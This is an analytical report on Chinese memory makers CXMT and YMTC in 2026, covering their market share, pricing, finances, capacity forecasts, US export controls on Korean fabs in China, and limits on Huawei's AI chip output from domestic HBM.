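Counterpoint and TrendForce nearly agree on CXMT's share of the DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint's earlier estimate was much lower. In August it put the share at 7%, according to TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground*. That estimate assumed CXMT's revenue had risen 716% in a year, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. CXMT then published its half-year accounts, which imply growth of roughly 1,000%, and within days Counterpoint raised its estimate to 10%.

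Wang and colleagues give CXMT's share of capacity in 2025 as 13% in one place and 11% in another. Their wafer figures imply that CXMT had 14% of the four largest makers' capacity at the end of that year, so 13% is about right for year-end once smaller companies are included. The 11% may be an average for the year, which would be lower because CXMT was expanding.

A narrowing price gap with its competitors explains much of CXMT's rise in revenue share. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT earned $8.6 billion in 2025, about 5% of the four largest makers' DRAM revenue, while shipping 9% of the world's bits. It therefore earned little more than half as much per bit as its competitors. By the first quarter of 2026, its prices were only 5% to 10% lower than theirs. At those prices, 9% of bits would bring in a little over 8% of revenue, about the share Counterpoint and TrendForce reported for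 that quarter. CXMT's revenue share could thus have risen from 5% to 8% without any increase in its share of bits shipped.

CXMT had gained volume earlier, when its chips were cheap. In September 2024 TrendForce reported that CXMT had about 5% of the market by production. Wang and colleagues put its share at 9% of bits for 2025. If the two figures are comparable, CXMT made its largest recent gain in volume before most of the price boom.

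The dip in the third quarter of 2026 also looks mostly like a price effect. CXMT's revenue grew 19% in yuan, while SK Hynix's rose 43% as it charged cloud companies much more. The fall may continue. Counterpoint expects competitors to sell more HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation of HBM, which CXMT does not make. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports the same forecast.

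### Price and volume

In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more memory, measured in bits, than in the previous quarter, and its average price rose by 57%. Its revenue rose by about 74% (1.11 × 1.57 = 1.74), mostly because of higher prices.

CXMT's average price had already risen by 63% and 68% in the two previous quarters. Over the three quarters together, it rose to 4.3 times its earlier level. Few factories could increase their output that much in nine months. Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's earnings mainly to the cycle and less to its technology and market position.

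The effects of price and volume are harder to separate in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT's revenue doubled, while the whole market grew by 59.5%. If CXMT's prices rose by 60%, near the middle of TrendForce's forecast for ordinary DRAM, it shipped about 25% more bits. But its revenue from server memory also overtook its revenue from phone memory for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. Server memory costs more per bit, so CXMT's average price may have risen by more than 60% and its volume by less than 25%.

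### Why Micron's lead is larger than it looks

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have capacity for 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. CXMT would still produce much less memory than Micron. Macquarie estimates that each CXMT wafer holds 65% as much memory as one made on the best processes, which would make 350,000 of them equivalent to about 228,000 of the best.

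That comparison somewhat exaggerates Micron's lead in bits, because Micron also runs older processes and uses some of its wafers for HBM. Comparing CXMT with the whole industry accounts for both. CXMT had 13% of the industry's capacity in 2025 and produced 9% of its bits, so it got about 70% as much memory from a wafer as the average manufacturer. Micron's revenue was still 2.2 times CXMT's in the third quarter of 2026.

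Wang and colleagues also forecast how many wafers each company will add. Working forwards and backwards from their figures for the end of 2026 gives these totals, in thousands of wafers a month:

| End of year | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron | CXMT | CXMT's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 705 | 535 | 355 | 265 | 14% |
| 2026 | 720 | 595 | 385 | 350 | 17% |
| 2027 | 770 | 655 | 475 | 420 | 18% |
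| 2028 | 880 | 745 | 590 | 500 | 18% |

On this forecast, CXMT adds 45% of the four companies' new capacity in 2026 but only 20% in 2028, when the others open their new factories. It comes closest to Micron at the end of 2026 and then falls further behind, even though it keeps growing.

CXMT's output was 720,000 wafers in one quarter, or 240,000 a month. Some reports make the company look much larger. *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*, by Maruccia, cites the quarterly figure, which happens to match Samsung's capacity for a single month.

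### How cheap Chinese memory is

CXMT's average price in the first quarter of 2026 was only 5% to 10% below the leaders' prices, though many people still expect Chinese memory to be cheap, as it was in 2024. Some of that difference arose because the leaders sell more server DRAM, which brings in more per gigabyte than phone or computer memory. CXMT's discount on an identical chip may therefore have been even smaller.

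A Korea Herald report from early 2026 appears to contradict this, citing industry sources who said CXMT was again selling DDR4 at about half the market price. Han and Li's *China's memory makers abandon low-price strategy* cited supply-chain sources who disputed talk of a price war and said CXMT had largely moved its development to DDR5.

Both accounts could be partly right. If DDR4 made up 10% of the bits CXMT sold, selling all of it at half price would lower the company's average price by only 5%. The discounts could then be real, but buyers could not infer much from them about the price of CXMT's main products. CXMT could hardly have sold most of its memory at half price, since it reported gross margins as high as 87% in the second quarter.

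Retail prices also suggest that the discount has largely disappeared. By July 2026 some DDR5 modules with CXMT chips cost more than Samsung's, according to Notebookcheck's *CXMT's "budget" DDR5 RAM is now pricier than Samsung's*. Shops and module makers add their own margins, so this is weaker evidence than CXMT's average price. Still, a manufacturer that can sell everything it makes has little reason to offer a discount. Customers abroad were also considering CXMT's chips because they could not get enough memory elsewhere.

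### Record results and the July listing

CXMT earned more in each quarter of 2026 than in the one before:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Profit for CXMT's shareholders | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.8 billion yuan | 24.8 billion yuan | 49% |
| Second | 99.5 billion yuan | 52.8 billion yuan | 53% |
| Third | 118.7 billion yuan | 54.4 billion yuan | 46% |

CXMT's first-half profit was 77.6 billion yuan (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026), well above the 50 to 57 billion the company had expected. That was about two-thirds of the combined profit of China's 12 listed memory companies, based on the total in Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026).

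郑 (2026) pointed out in *长鑫科技第三季度营收超千亿，但净利润环比仅增长3%* that CXMT's net profit grew by only 3% from the second quarter to the third. Gross profit increased by nearly 20 billion yuan and the gross margin rose to 89.5%, so production costs do not explain the slow growth. Research does not explain it either, because it cost 4.2 billion yuan in total. Much of the additional gross profit probably went to tax and to outside investors in CXMT's factories.

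CXMT listed on Shanghai's STAR Market on 27 July. Its shares rose 466% on the first day, according to Asianet Newsable, which put the money raised at $8.6 billion. The Korea Times gives 66.6 billion yuan, or nearly $10 billion. The second figure is about 15% higher, possibly because the first leaves out the extra shares that underwriters can often sell if demand is strong, which can be up to 15% of the number first planned.

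CXMT raised about twice the 29.5 billion yuan that its prospectus had assigned to improving production and to research. The prospectus set aside 7.5 billion of that 29.5 billion yuan for upgrading mass-production lines, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. It describes moving existing lines to newer processes and more valuable products. That spending should mainly increase the memory CXMT gets from each wafer.

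The listing mattered less to CXMT's finances than the shortage did. The company had 285 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, more than four times what it had raised from the share sale. Its profit for the first nine months was twice the amount raised.

CXMT was the most valuable company on mainland China's stock markets until the bank ICBC overtook it on 15 October. CXMT's shares fell by about 25% in the month to 30 October, as investors questioned how long AI construction could continue.

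### Who receives the factories' profits

CXMT holds minority stakes in two of its main factory companies. It is entitled to 30.68% of the profits of Changxin Xinqiao and 31.72% of those of Changxin Jidian in Beijing. Agreements with other shareholders give it 73.01% and 75.32% of the votes, respectively, so accounting rules let it include all of both companies' revenue and profit in its own accounts.

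If Changxin Xinqiao earns 100 yuan, CXMT's consolidated profit rises by 100 yuan, but only about 31 yuan belongs to CXMT's shareholders. The accounts list the other 69 as profit for minority interests, the factory's outside investors.

In 2025 the whole group earned 7.14 billion yuan, of which CXMT's shareholders were entitled to 1.87 billion. Wang and colleagues warn that the consolidated figure therefore overstates the shareholders' profit roughly fourfold. That was true for 2025 but not for the first quarter of 2026, when the group earned $4.8 billion, or roughly 33 billion yuan, and CXMT's shareholders were entitled to about three-quarters of it.

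A rough calculation shows how the ratio could change so much. With CXMT entitled to about 31% of the two factory companies' profits, the 2025 figures imply that those companies earned about 7.6 billion yuan and the rest of the group lost about 0.5 billion. In early 2026, the factory companies would have earned around 12 billion yuan, and the rest of the group, whose profits belonged entirely to CXMT's shareholders, over 20 billion. The profits in the quarterly table above already exclude the outside investors' share.

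Wang and colleagues also argue that these voting agreements undermine CXMT's statement that nobody controls it. But the agreements show only that CXMT controls its factories, not who controls CXMT itself.

### The next factories

CXMT is building two more DRAM factories, in Shanghai and Hefei, and is in funding talks about another in Beijing. With the three it already runs, they could raise its capacity above 600,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. The Shanghai factory, by far the largest, should have two to three times the capacity of CXMT's current Hefei site, with machines arriving in the second half of 2026 and volume production starting in 2027. The planned Beijing factory would also have a research line for NAND, which CXMT does not sell today.

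New production lines usually need nine to twelve months to reach useful yields, so much of the equipment CXMT installed in 2026 will add little to its memory output until 2027.

Morgan Stanley, like Wang and colleagues, expects CXMT to reach about 500,000 wafers a month in 2028, but it puts this at 15% of world capacity, compared with their 17%. It also expects CXMT's shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 40% a year from 2025 to 2028, reaching 2.7 times their 2025 level. Capacity would grow to only 1.9 times its 2025 level, so CXMT would need to get about 45% more memory from each wafer. That is plausible if most production moves to the G5 process and CXMT's claim of at least 50% more chips per wafer is accurate.

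The research firm Citrini has a much higher forecast of 950,000 wafers a month by 2030. To reach that level, CXMT would have to almost double its capacity between 2028 and 2030, although Wang and colleagues expect it to add only 70,000 to 85,000 wafers in each of the next few years. Citrini considers access to advanced equipment the main limit now that money is plentiful, so its forecast would require CXMT to overcome that limit very quickly.

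### YMTC's gains in NAND

YMTC has gained more market share in NAND flash than CXMT has in DRAM, despite being on the Entity List. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits, ranking third behind Samsung (24%) and SK Hynix (21%). Its shipments were about 50% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth among the six largest makers, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：长江存储 NAND 闪存比特出货量位居第三，同比增长约 50%* (2026).

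YMTC ranked fifth by revenue, with a 13% share. It sells relatively little to data centres, where flash drives bring in more revenue per bit. These drives also need a controller, the chip that decides where to store data and corrects errors, and YMTC's controllers are still behind its competitors'. Even so, its revenue share had risen from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later.

YMTC is missing from TrendForce's latest ranking, which covers only publicly listed companies. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* reports that Japan's Kioxia is third with 15%, followed by Micron with 14.5% and America's SanDisk with 11%. The shares and revenues in that ranking imply a total market of about $100 billion, of which the top five listed companies earned $86 billion. The remaining 14% could include YMTC's 13%, so the ranking is consistent with Counterpoint's estimate.

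YMTC has already overtaken Samsung in China's NAND market. It had a 38.5% share in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Samsung's 33.5%, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Tom's Hardware cites.

YMTC also plans to sell shares in Shanghai to raise 33 billion yuan for production upgrades and research. It earned slightly more than that in the first quarter of 2026.

YMTC's two factories in Wuhan can process about 200,000 wafers a month. A third factory should add 50,000 by 2027 and eventually 100,000, but YMTC has set aside about half of the new factory's output for DRAM. Counterpoint says YMTC is the only NAND maker about to add substantial wafer capacity. It expects YMTC's share of bits to rise again in 2027, but does not think the new factory will be enough to change the direction of prices.

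## What has changed for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

CXMT and YMTC gained market share in 2026 from competitors that were earning record profits. SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, up from 47% a year earlier (SK hynix, 2026). Samsung's operating profit rose almost ninefold to 107.4 trillion won, 99.1% of it from chips (The Free Press Journal, *Samsung's Q3 Operating Profit Soars 783% As AI Boom Drives Record Earnings*, 2026). Micron's revenue for the quarter to 3 September was $54.2 billion, nearly five times the figure a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87% (Asianet Newsable, *MU Stock Drops After Hours*, 2026).

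### A smaller share of a much larger market

The DRAM market grew so much that losing a few points of market share did little damage to CXMT's competitors. Their combined share of world revenue fell from 95% in the third quarter of 2025 to 91% a year later, according to Counterpoint. Over the same period the market more than quadrupled, so their quarterly revenue rose from about $39 billion to $175 billion. The four points they lost were worth about $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

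Even that figure overstates the revenue they lost to CXMT. The leaders were already selling nearly everything they could make, so they could have filled few of the orders that went to CXMT. The extra Chinese supply may have held prices down slightly, but prices were rising so fast that the effect would be hard to detect.

A chip costs about the same to make whatever it sells for, so most of a price increase becomes profit. Between the second and third quarters, SK Hynix's revenue rose by 25.3 trillion won and its operating profit by 22.8 trillion, or 90% of the extra revenue. It shipped about 10% more DRAM, and its average price rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026).

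SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from about 39% to 25% in the year to mid-2026, while CXMT gained only six points and Samsung and Micron together gained about seven. The most likely reason for SK Hynix's decline is that it depended heavily on HBM, and ordinary memory prices rose faster than HBM prices.

Samsung also has to buy memory for its phones. Its division for phones and other devices lost 0.8 trillion won in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *Samsung Q3 Operating Income Surges* (2026). Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026) links the loss to higher memory costs.

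### Losing customers inside China

The clearest losses are in China's NAND market, where YMTC has overtaken Samsung. YMTC's share rose by 10.5 percentage points between full-year 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures in The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* (2026). Samsung's share fell by 2.5 points, and SK Hynix's fell by 3 points to 17%.

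A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes part of the Korean losses to American controls, which made it harder for the two companies to modernise their Chinese factories. But the combined share of the remaining suppliers fell from 16% to 11%, proportionally a much steeper drop than the Korean companies', and these suppliers include Kioxia, SanDisk and Micron, which do not make NAND in China. The controls on Korean factories therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and YMTC's growth is probably the larger part.

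Chinese DRAM makers are finding their first openings in ordinary memory for phones and computers, Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times. Beijing instructs state-backed buyers to choose Chinese products, and private companies want to protect themselves against losing foreign suppliers. Khawaja argues that these purchases can lower prices abroad even if CXMT exports nothing. When a Chinese phone maker switches from Samsung to CXMT, for example, Samsung has to find another buyer for its chips. The effect should be weak during a shortage and much stronger afterward.

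Chinese cloud companies still want Korean memory for their servers. In October 2026 South Korean media reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts with Samsung and SK Hynix, and that some wanted to extend them to 2035. If these reports are right, Alibaba does not want to rely on CXMT alone for server memory, even though it is a CXMT shareholder.

In May 2023 China's internet regulator said Micron's products had failed a security review and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ban, but would keep selling to Chinese phone and car makers. Beijing had thus removed a competitor from part of the server market before CXMT had much to sell there, though Samsung and SK Hynix could also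 benefit.

The Micron unit that sells phone and computer memory worldwide was the only one of the company's four to ship fewer bits in the latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026). Its revenue still rose by 14%, and its operating margin reached 88%, the highest in the company. Chinese competition could explain the lower volume, but so could customers buying less at such high prices, or Micron giving priority to data centres. The high margin makes it unlikely that CXMT is forcing Micron to cut prices.

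### The Korean factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory in China, so American limits on tools for factories there affect them too. The figures below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* (2026).

| Factory | Owner | Share of the owner's output | Investment in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | 40% of NAND | 465 billion won | +68% |
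| Wuxi | SK Hynix | 40% of DRAM | 581 billion won | +102% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | 30% of NAND | 441 billion won | +52% |

Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) puts Dalian's share lower, at about a fifth. It also lists Samsung's chip packaging and testing plant in Suzhou and SK Hynix's in Chongqing.

SK Hynix's Wuxi plant is the largest DRAM operation exposed to the export controls. If it accounts for 40% of the capacity that Wang and colleagues estimate for SK Hynix, it can process over 200,000 wafers a month, not far below CXMT's entire output of 240,000 at the end of 2025. Stopping production there would make the world's memory shortage much worse, which gives Washington a reason to keep the plant supplied.

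At first the United States let these factories operate almost as before. It gave them "validated end-user" status, which allows a named plant to receive controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. In 2023 it widened SK Hynix's authorisation, in effect letting the company bring in American tools indefinitely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's plant and both of SK Hynix's operations in China from the list of validated end-users, and their authorisations ended on 31 December 2025. On 30 December, two people familiar with the matter said Washington had granted both companies licences for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025).

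The yearly licences limit how much equipment the companies may import. BIS has said it will approve what the factories need to keep operating, but not tools for expanding them or upgrading their technology. This is stricter than the general presumption of approval for plants with owners in partner countries. The companies also have to plan around one-year licences, although their factories run for decades.

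### Upgrading without adding wafers

Operating a factory is not easy to distinguish from upgrading it. Samsung is converting its Xi'an factory from NAND with about 200 layers to a 286-layer product. According to one of Reuters' sources, it aims to process 5,000 wafers a month of the new product in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. Samsung says the project follows American rules and does not expand capacity.

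That is consistent with the usual measure of capacity, the number of wafers. But if nothing else about the design changed, moving from 200 layers of memory on each wafer to 286 means Xi'an could ship about 43% more bits without processing more wafers.

SK Hynix wants to upgrade its Dalian factory from 192-layer chips to 240 layers or more. One source told Reuters that the company's authorisation allows up to 240. Reuters could not establish which licences American officials had granted for either company's upgrade, so it is unclear how the projects fit with BIS's refusal to approve new technology. Equipment already in the factories, or bought outside the United States, might be enough for some of the work.

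Chinese chipmaking tools could offer another way around the restrictions. The two companies reportedly spent two years testing such tools for their factories in China. Both denied the report, saying they had not done any testing that violated American regulations. If they did adopt the tools, controls meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking would have helped Chinese toolmakers win two of the world's most demanding customers.

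### The empty hall at Dalian

SK Hynix's largest dispute with Washington is over a second building at Dalian, which contains an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a chip factory installs its machines. Korea JoongAng Daily cited reports that the building would start production in 2027 and add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, raising the site's capacity by half.

The company argues that filling the hall would not count as expansion because it finished the cleanroom in 2023. The Commerce Department does not accept this. At a late October 2026 meeting, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler maintained that the United States would not allow more American tools for upgrades or expansion in China, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department had not formally rejected the application.

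SK Hynix would also need a waiver from the Treasury to buy equipment for its factories in China, because of American restrictions on investment there, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *路透：美国对华出口限制令SK海力士纽约建厂计划受阻* (2026). The Treasury said it would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

The dispute has now affected a project in the United States. Solidigm, the American subsidiary that runs the Dalian business, planned to spend $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York. It wanted revenue from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them and made the investment conditional on the licences. The licences had still not been granted when New York officials said on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the plan.

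The Jakarta Post's *SK Hynix drops plans for $45b chip factory in New York* (2026) cites a source who said weaker demand for NAND had also contributed to the decision. SK Hynix had suspended plans to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange in October. The United States may have lost the factory because of the Commerce Department's refusal, but the company might have postponed it anyway.

The US government is still pressing SK Hynix to build factories in America. Asianet Newsable reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has threatened tariffs on chipmakers that do not. Such a company has to pay for new American factories while keeping its older Chinese ones competitive.

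The Dalian factory also needs a licence for equipment to keep its existing lines running in 2027. SK Hynix and the Commerce Department were negotiating this separately in early November, and The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) reported that talks on the year's permits were continuing. Under its stated policy, BIS is likely to approve equipment for maintenance, though the companies may again have to wait until the last days of December.

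### What the MATCH Act would mean for these plants

The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, would extend the limits to more equipment from American allies. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act's ban on immersion DUV machines would cover every factory in China, including foreign-owned ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Without an exemption, Samsung and SK Hynix could not buy these machines for their Chinese plants, even from ASML.

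The draft exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned factories, and those in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian could all qualify. But the clause mentions only exports. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) points out that the exemption may not cover repairs, calibration or software updates for machines already there.

SK Hynix could have permission to import a new DUV machine for its Wuxi DRAM factory and still be unable to get an old one repaired. Wuxi would have the most to lose, because a DRAM factory depends more on its lithography machines than a NAND factory does.

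The exemption would spare foreign-owned plants from the new ban, but the Commerce Department could still refuse licences under the existing rules, so it would not settle the Dalian dispute either.

The act could nevertheless help the Korean companies by slowing their competitors. It names CXMT and YMTC, which would lose access to much of the equipment and servicing they still buy abroad. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports the view that slowing them would help Samsung and SK Hynix keep their hold on the memory market. This benefit would take years to appear, but a gap in servicing could disrupt the Korean companies' production as soon as an important machine broke down.

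### Foreign customers for Chinese memory

The shortage has given CXMT a chance to sell outside China. Maruccia reports that Corsair, an American company that sells memory modules to people who build their own computers, and other brands are using more CXMT chips. CXMT cannot yet make chips for the fastest DDR5 modules, which enthusiasts run well above standard speeds, but it can still compete for most of the market for ordinary computers.

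Larger manufacturers have to test a new supplier's chips before using them, because a memory fault can make a whole product unreliable. Khawaja says customers outside China are now approving Chinese chips. Once a computer maker has approved CXMT's chips, CXMT can remain its second or third supplier after the shortage ends. Even a buyer that returns to Samsung could use CXMT's price to negotiate a lower price there.

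American law does not generally forbid private companies to buy CXMT memory, but it makes products that contain it harder to sell to the government. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list restricts only that department's purchases. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 will prohibit federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC.

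These rules can affect products that the government never buys. Suppose a laptop maker sells 5% of one model to federal agencies and wants to put CXMT memory in the rest. It would have to make two versions and keep records of which memory went into each. If CXMT offered only a small discount, using approved memory in every laptop might cost less.

Political pressure can also stop a purchase before any ban applies. In October 2022, Apple shelved its plan to use YMTC flash in iPhones after members of Congress criticised the plan, and before YMTC was added to the Entity List. A phone maker considering CXMT memory today has to allow for the same kind of criticism, and for the chance that new controls on chipmaking tools will reduce CXMT's output after the phone maker has approved its chips.

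YMTC is trying to enter the more profitable market for server storage. Counterpoint expects server products to provide nearly 39% of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost none in 2024. Counterpoint research director MS Hwang doubts that success with Chinese cloud companies will automatically bring foreign customers. But YMTC already puts pressure on its competitors through patents. Samsung has reportedly licensed them, SK Hynix was said to be in talks to do the same, and YMTC has sued Micron for infringement.

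### Could Chinese factories cause a glut?

All memory makers are at risk if AI companies cut spending just as new factories open. Khawaja expects the leaders would then move capacity from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, where CXMT is strongest. If they use 15 of every 100 wafers for HBM, moving all 15 back would raise their ordinary DRAM output by about 18% without a new factory.

Most of the excess chips in 2028 would come from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, rather than CXMT. Wang and colleagues forecast that the four largest makers will add about 665,000 DRAM wafers a month between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. CXMT accounts for 150,000 of these, or 23%, and each of its wafers holds less memory than the leaders' best.

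Khawaja thinks China is unlikely to cause a glut soon because Chinese makers cannot get enough advanced equipment. The leading makers cannot expand quickly either. Samsung said in July that it did not expect a meaningful increase in wafer capacity before 2028. Micron will spend most of its planned increase in investment on construction, largely to add factory space from late 2028.

All three companies predict a long shortage. Samsung expects a tight market until 2028 and SK Hynix until 2030, while Micron says it cannot see when supply and demand will balance. These forecasts come from companies that want customers to sign contracts now, and investors have not fully accepted them. By late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by more than half from their peak (cash.ch, *SK Hynix übertrifft Erwartungen*, 2026), but were still well above their price at the end of 2025.

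NAND already gives some reason for doubt. Micron had predicted much tighter supplies of both memory and storage in 2027 and 2028, but NAND prices then fell across every product line in November. TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders sharply. YMTC is expanding in NAND despite four years on the Entity List, so tool controls protect the leaders less there than Khawaja's argument suggests for the industry as a whole.

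Long-term contracts should soften a fall in DRAM prices. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements usually last five years and let prices move within an agreed range. Samsung wants similar contracts for 60% to 70% of its capacity until 2030.

SK Hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under discussion. Customers could reduce those orders if their own AI sales were weaker than expected. CXMT would then compete with SK Hynix for buyers who had not signed.

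Long construction times make a DRAM glut before 2028 unlikely, but they could make a later one worse. A company that has spent three years building a factory will usually equip and run it even if prices have fallen, because it cannot recover the cost of the building. Samsung increased its chip investment by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won, and plans to spend more in 2027. Much of the resulting capacity will start production too far in the future for the companies to predict demand reliably.

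Earlier slumps ended partly because weaker companies such as Qimonda and Elpida went bankrupt. CXMT has higher costs than the leaders and would probably start losing money before them in another slump. But its cash at the end of September was about 17 times its loss in 2023, its worst year. Its new factories will use some of that cash, and it could lose more than it did in 2023 because it is larger. Even so, with local governments among its biggest shareholders, CXMT could keep producing through a slump that would put an ordinary competitor out of business. The leaders would then have to wait longer for prices to recover.

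## How much AI computing power Chinese memory can support

An AI processor needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a package that joins them, so the scarcest part limits how many processors a company can make. A company with enough logic dies for 1,000 processors but enough HBM for 300 can build only 300, and more dies would not raise that number. In China, the scarcest part used to be the logic die but is now HBM.

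### From too few dies to too little memory

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million of them, in violation of American export controls. Meanwhile, SMIC was expanding. By their conservative estimate, it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025 and would reach 60,000 in 2026.

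Even 20,000 wafers a month, the much lower estimate for SMIC's main advanced process, would be ample. At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields about 79 working dies for Huawei's Ascend 950, enough for 39 processors. A million processors a year would then take about 2,100 wafers a month, or about 10,400 with three times as many defects. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* also suggests that SMIC has enough capacity. If SMIC used half its advanced capacity for Huawei and fewer than half the dies worked, Huawei would still get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 alone.

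Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million of its 910C processors in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM, but no more than 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. In trade talks that year, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or on access to TSMC, which supports their estimate that a shortage of HBM would limit production.

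Memory has become a tighter limit on AI chips in general. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed would increase about 127-fold in ten years, but memory capacity and bandwidth only about 8-fold.

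### The estimate for 2026

Because processors differ so much in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each one's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. It normally compares speeds on 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The older 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format used in this comparison, so Epoch AI compares it on 16-bit arithmetic instead. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

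In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend processors that year. The H100-equivalents in each row below are calculated from Epoch's totals.

| Processor | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, including some that smuggling in 2025 freed up | 430,000 | 339,000 | 39% |
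| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 | |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year equal 23 million H100s in computing power, about 26 times Huawei's total. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei gets three times as much of its computing power from processors with ordinary memory as from those with Chinese HBM.

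The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM come from a model with these main steps:

1. It starts from Wang and colleagues' forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later.
2. It applies the five-month delay from wafer to processor, so processors finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026. This delay, together with treating the wafer figures as year-end rates, cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.
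3. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and adds XMC's much smaller output.
4. It converts the wafers into working memory and assumes that each 950DT uses 96 gigabytes, in four stacks. Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte version, but that probably needs twelve-die stacks, which are harder for CXMT to make.

A rough version of this calculation gives a lower result than Epoch AI's. If CXMT raises production evenly, it would start about 111,000 HBM wafers in the relevant twelve months. At around 700 gigabytes a wafer and the 25% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate, those wafers would provide 19 million gigabytes of working memory. Huawei's share, together with XMC's output, would be enough for about 170,000 processors before any packaging failures. Epoch AI must therefore assume better yields or more memory per wafer.

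### Why some gaps are much larger

Epoch AI also says that Nvidia will out-produce Huawei nearly 200 times over in 2026 and about 100 times over in 2028, counting only Huawei processors that use HBM from CXMT and XMC. These figures leave out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR. For everything Huawei will actually make in 2026, the gap is 26 times.

A company's computing power equals the amount of HBM it can use multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Nvidia's advantage in each can therefore be multiplied to give the total gap:

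| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
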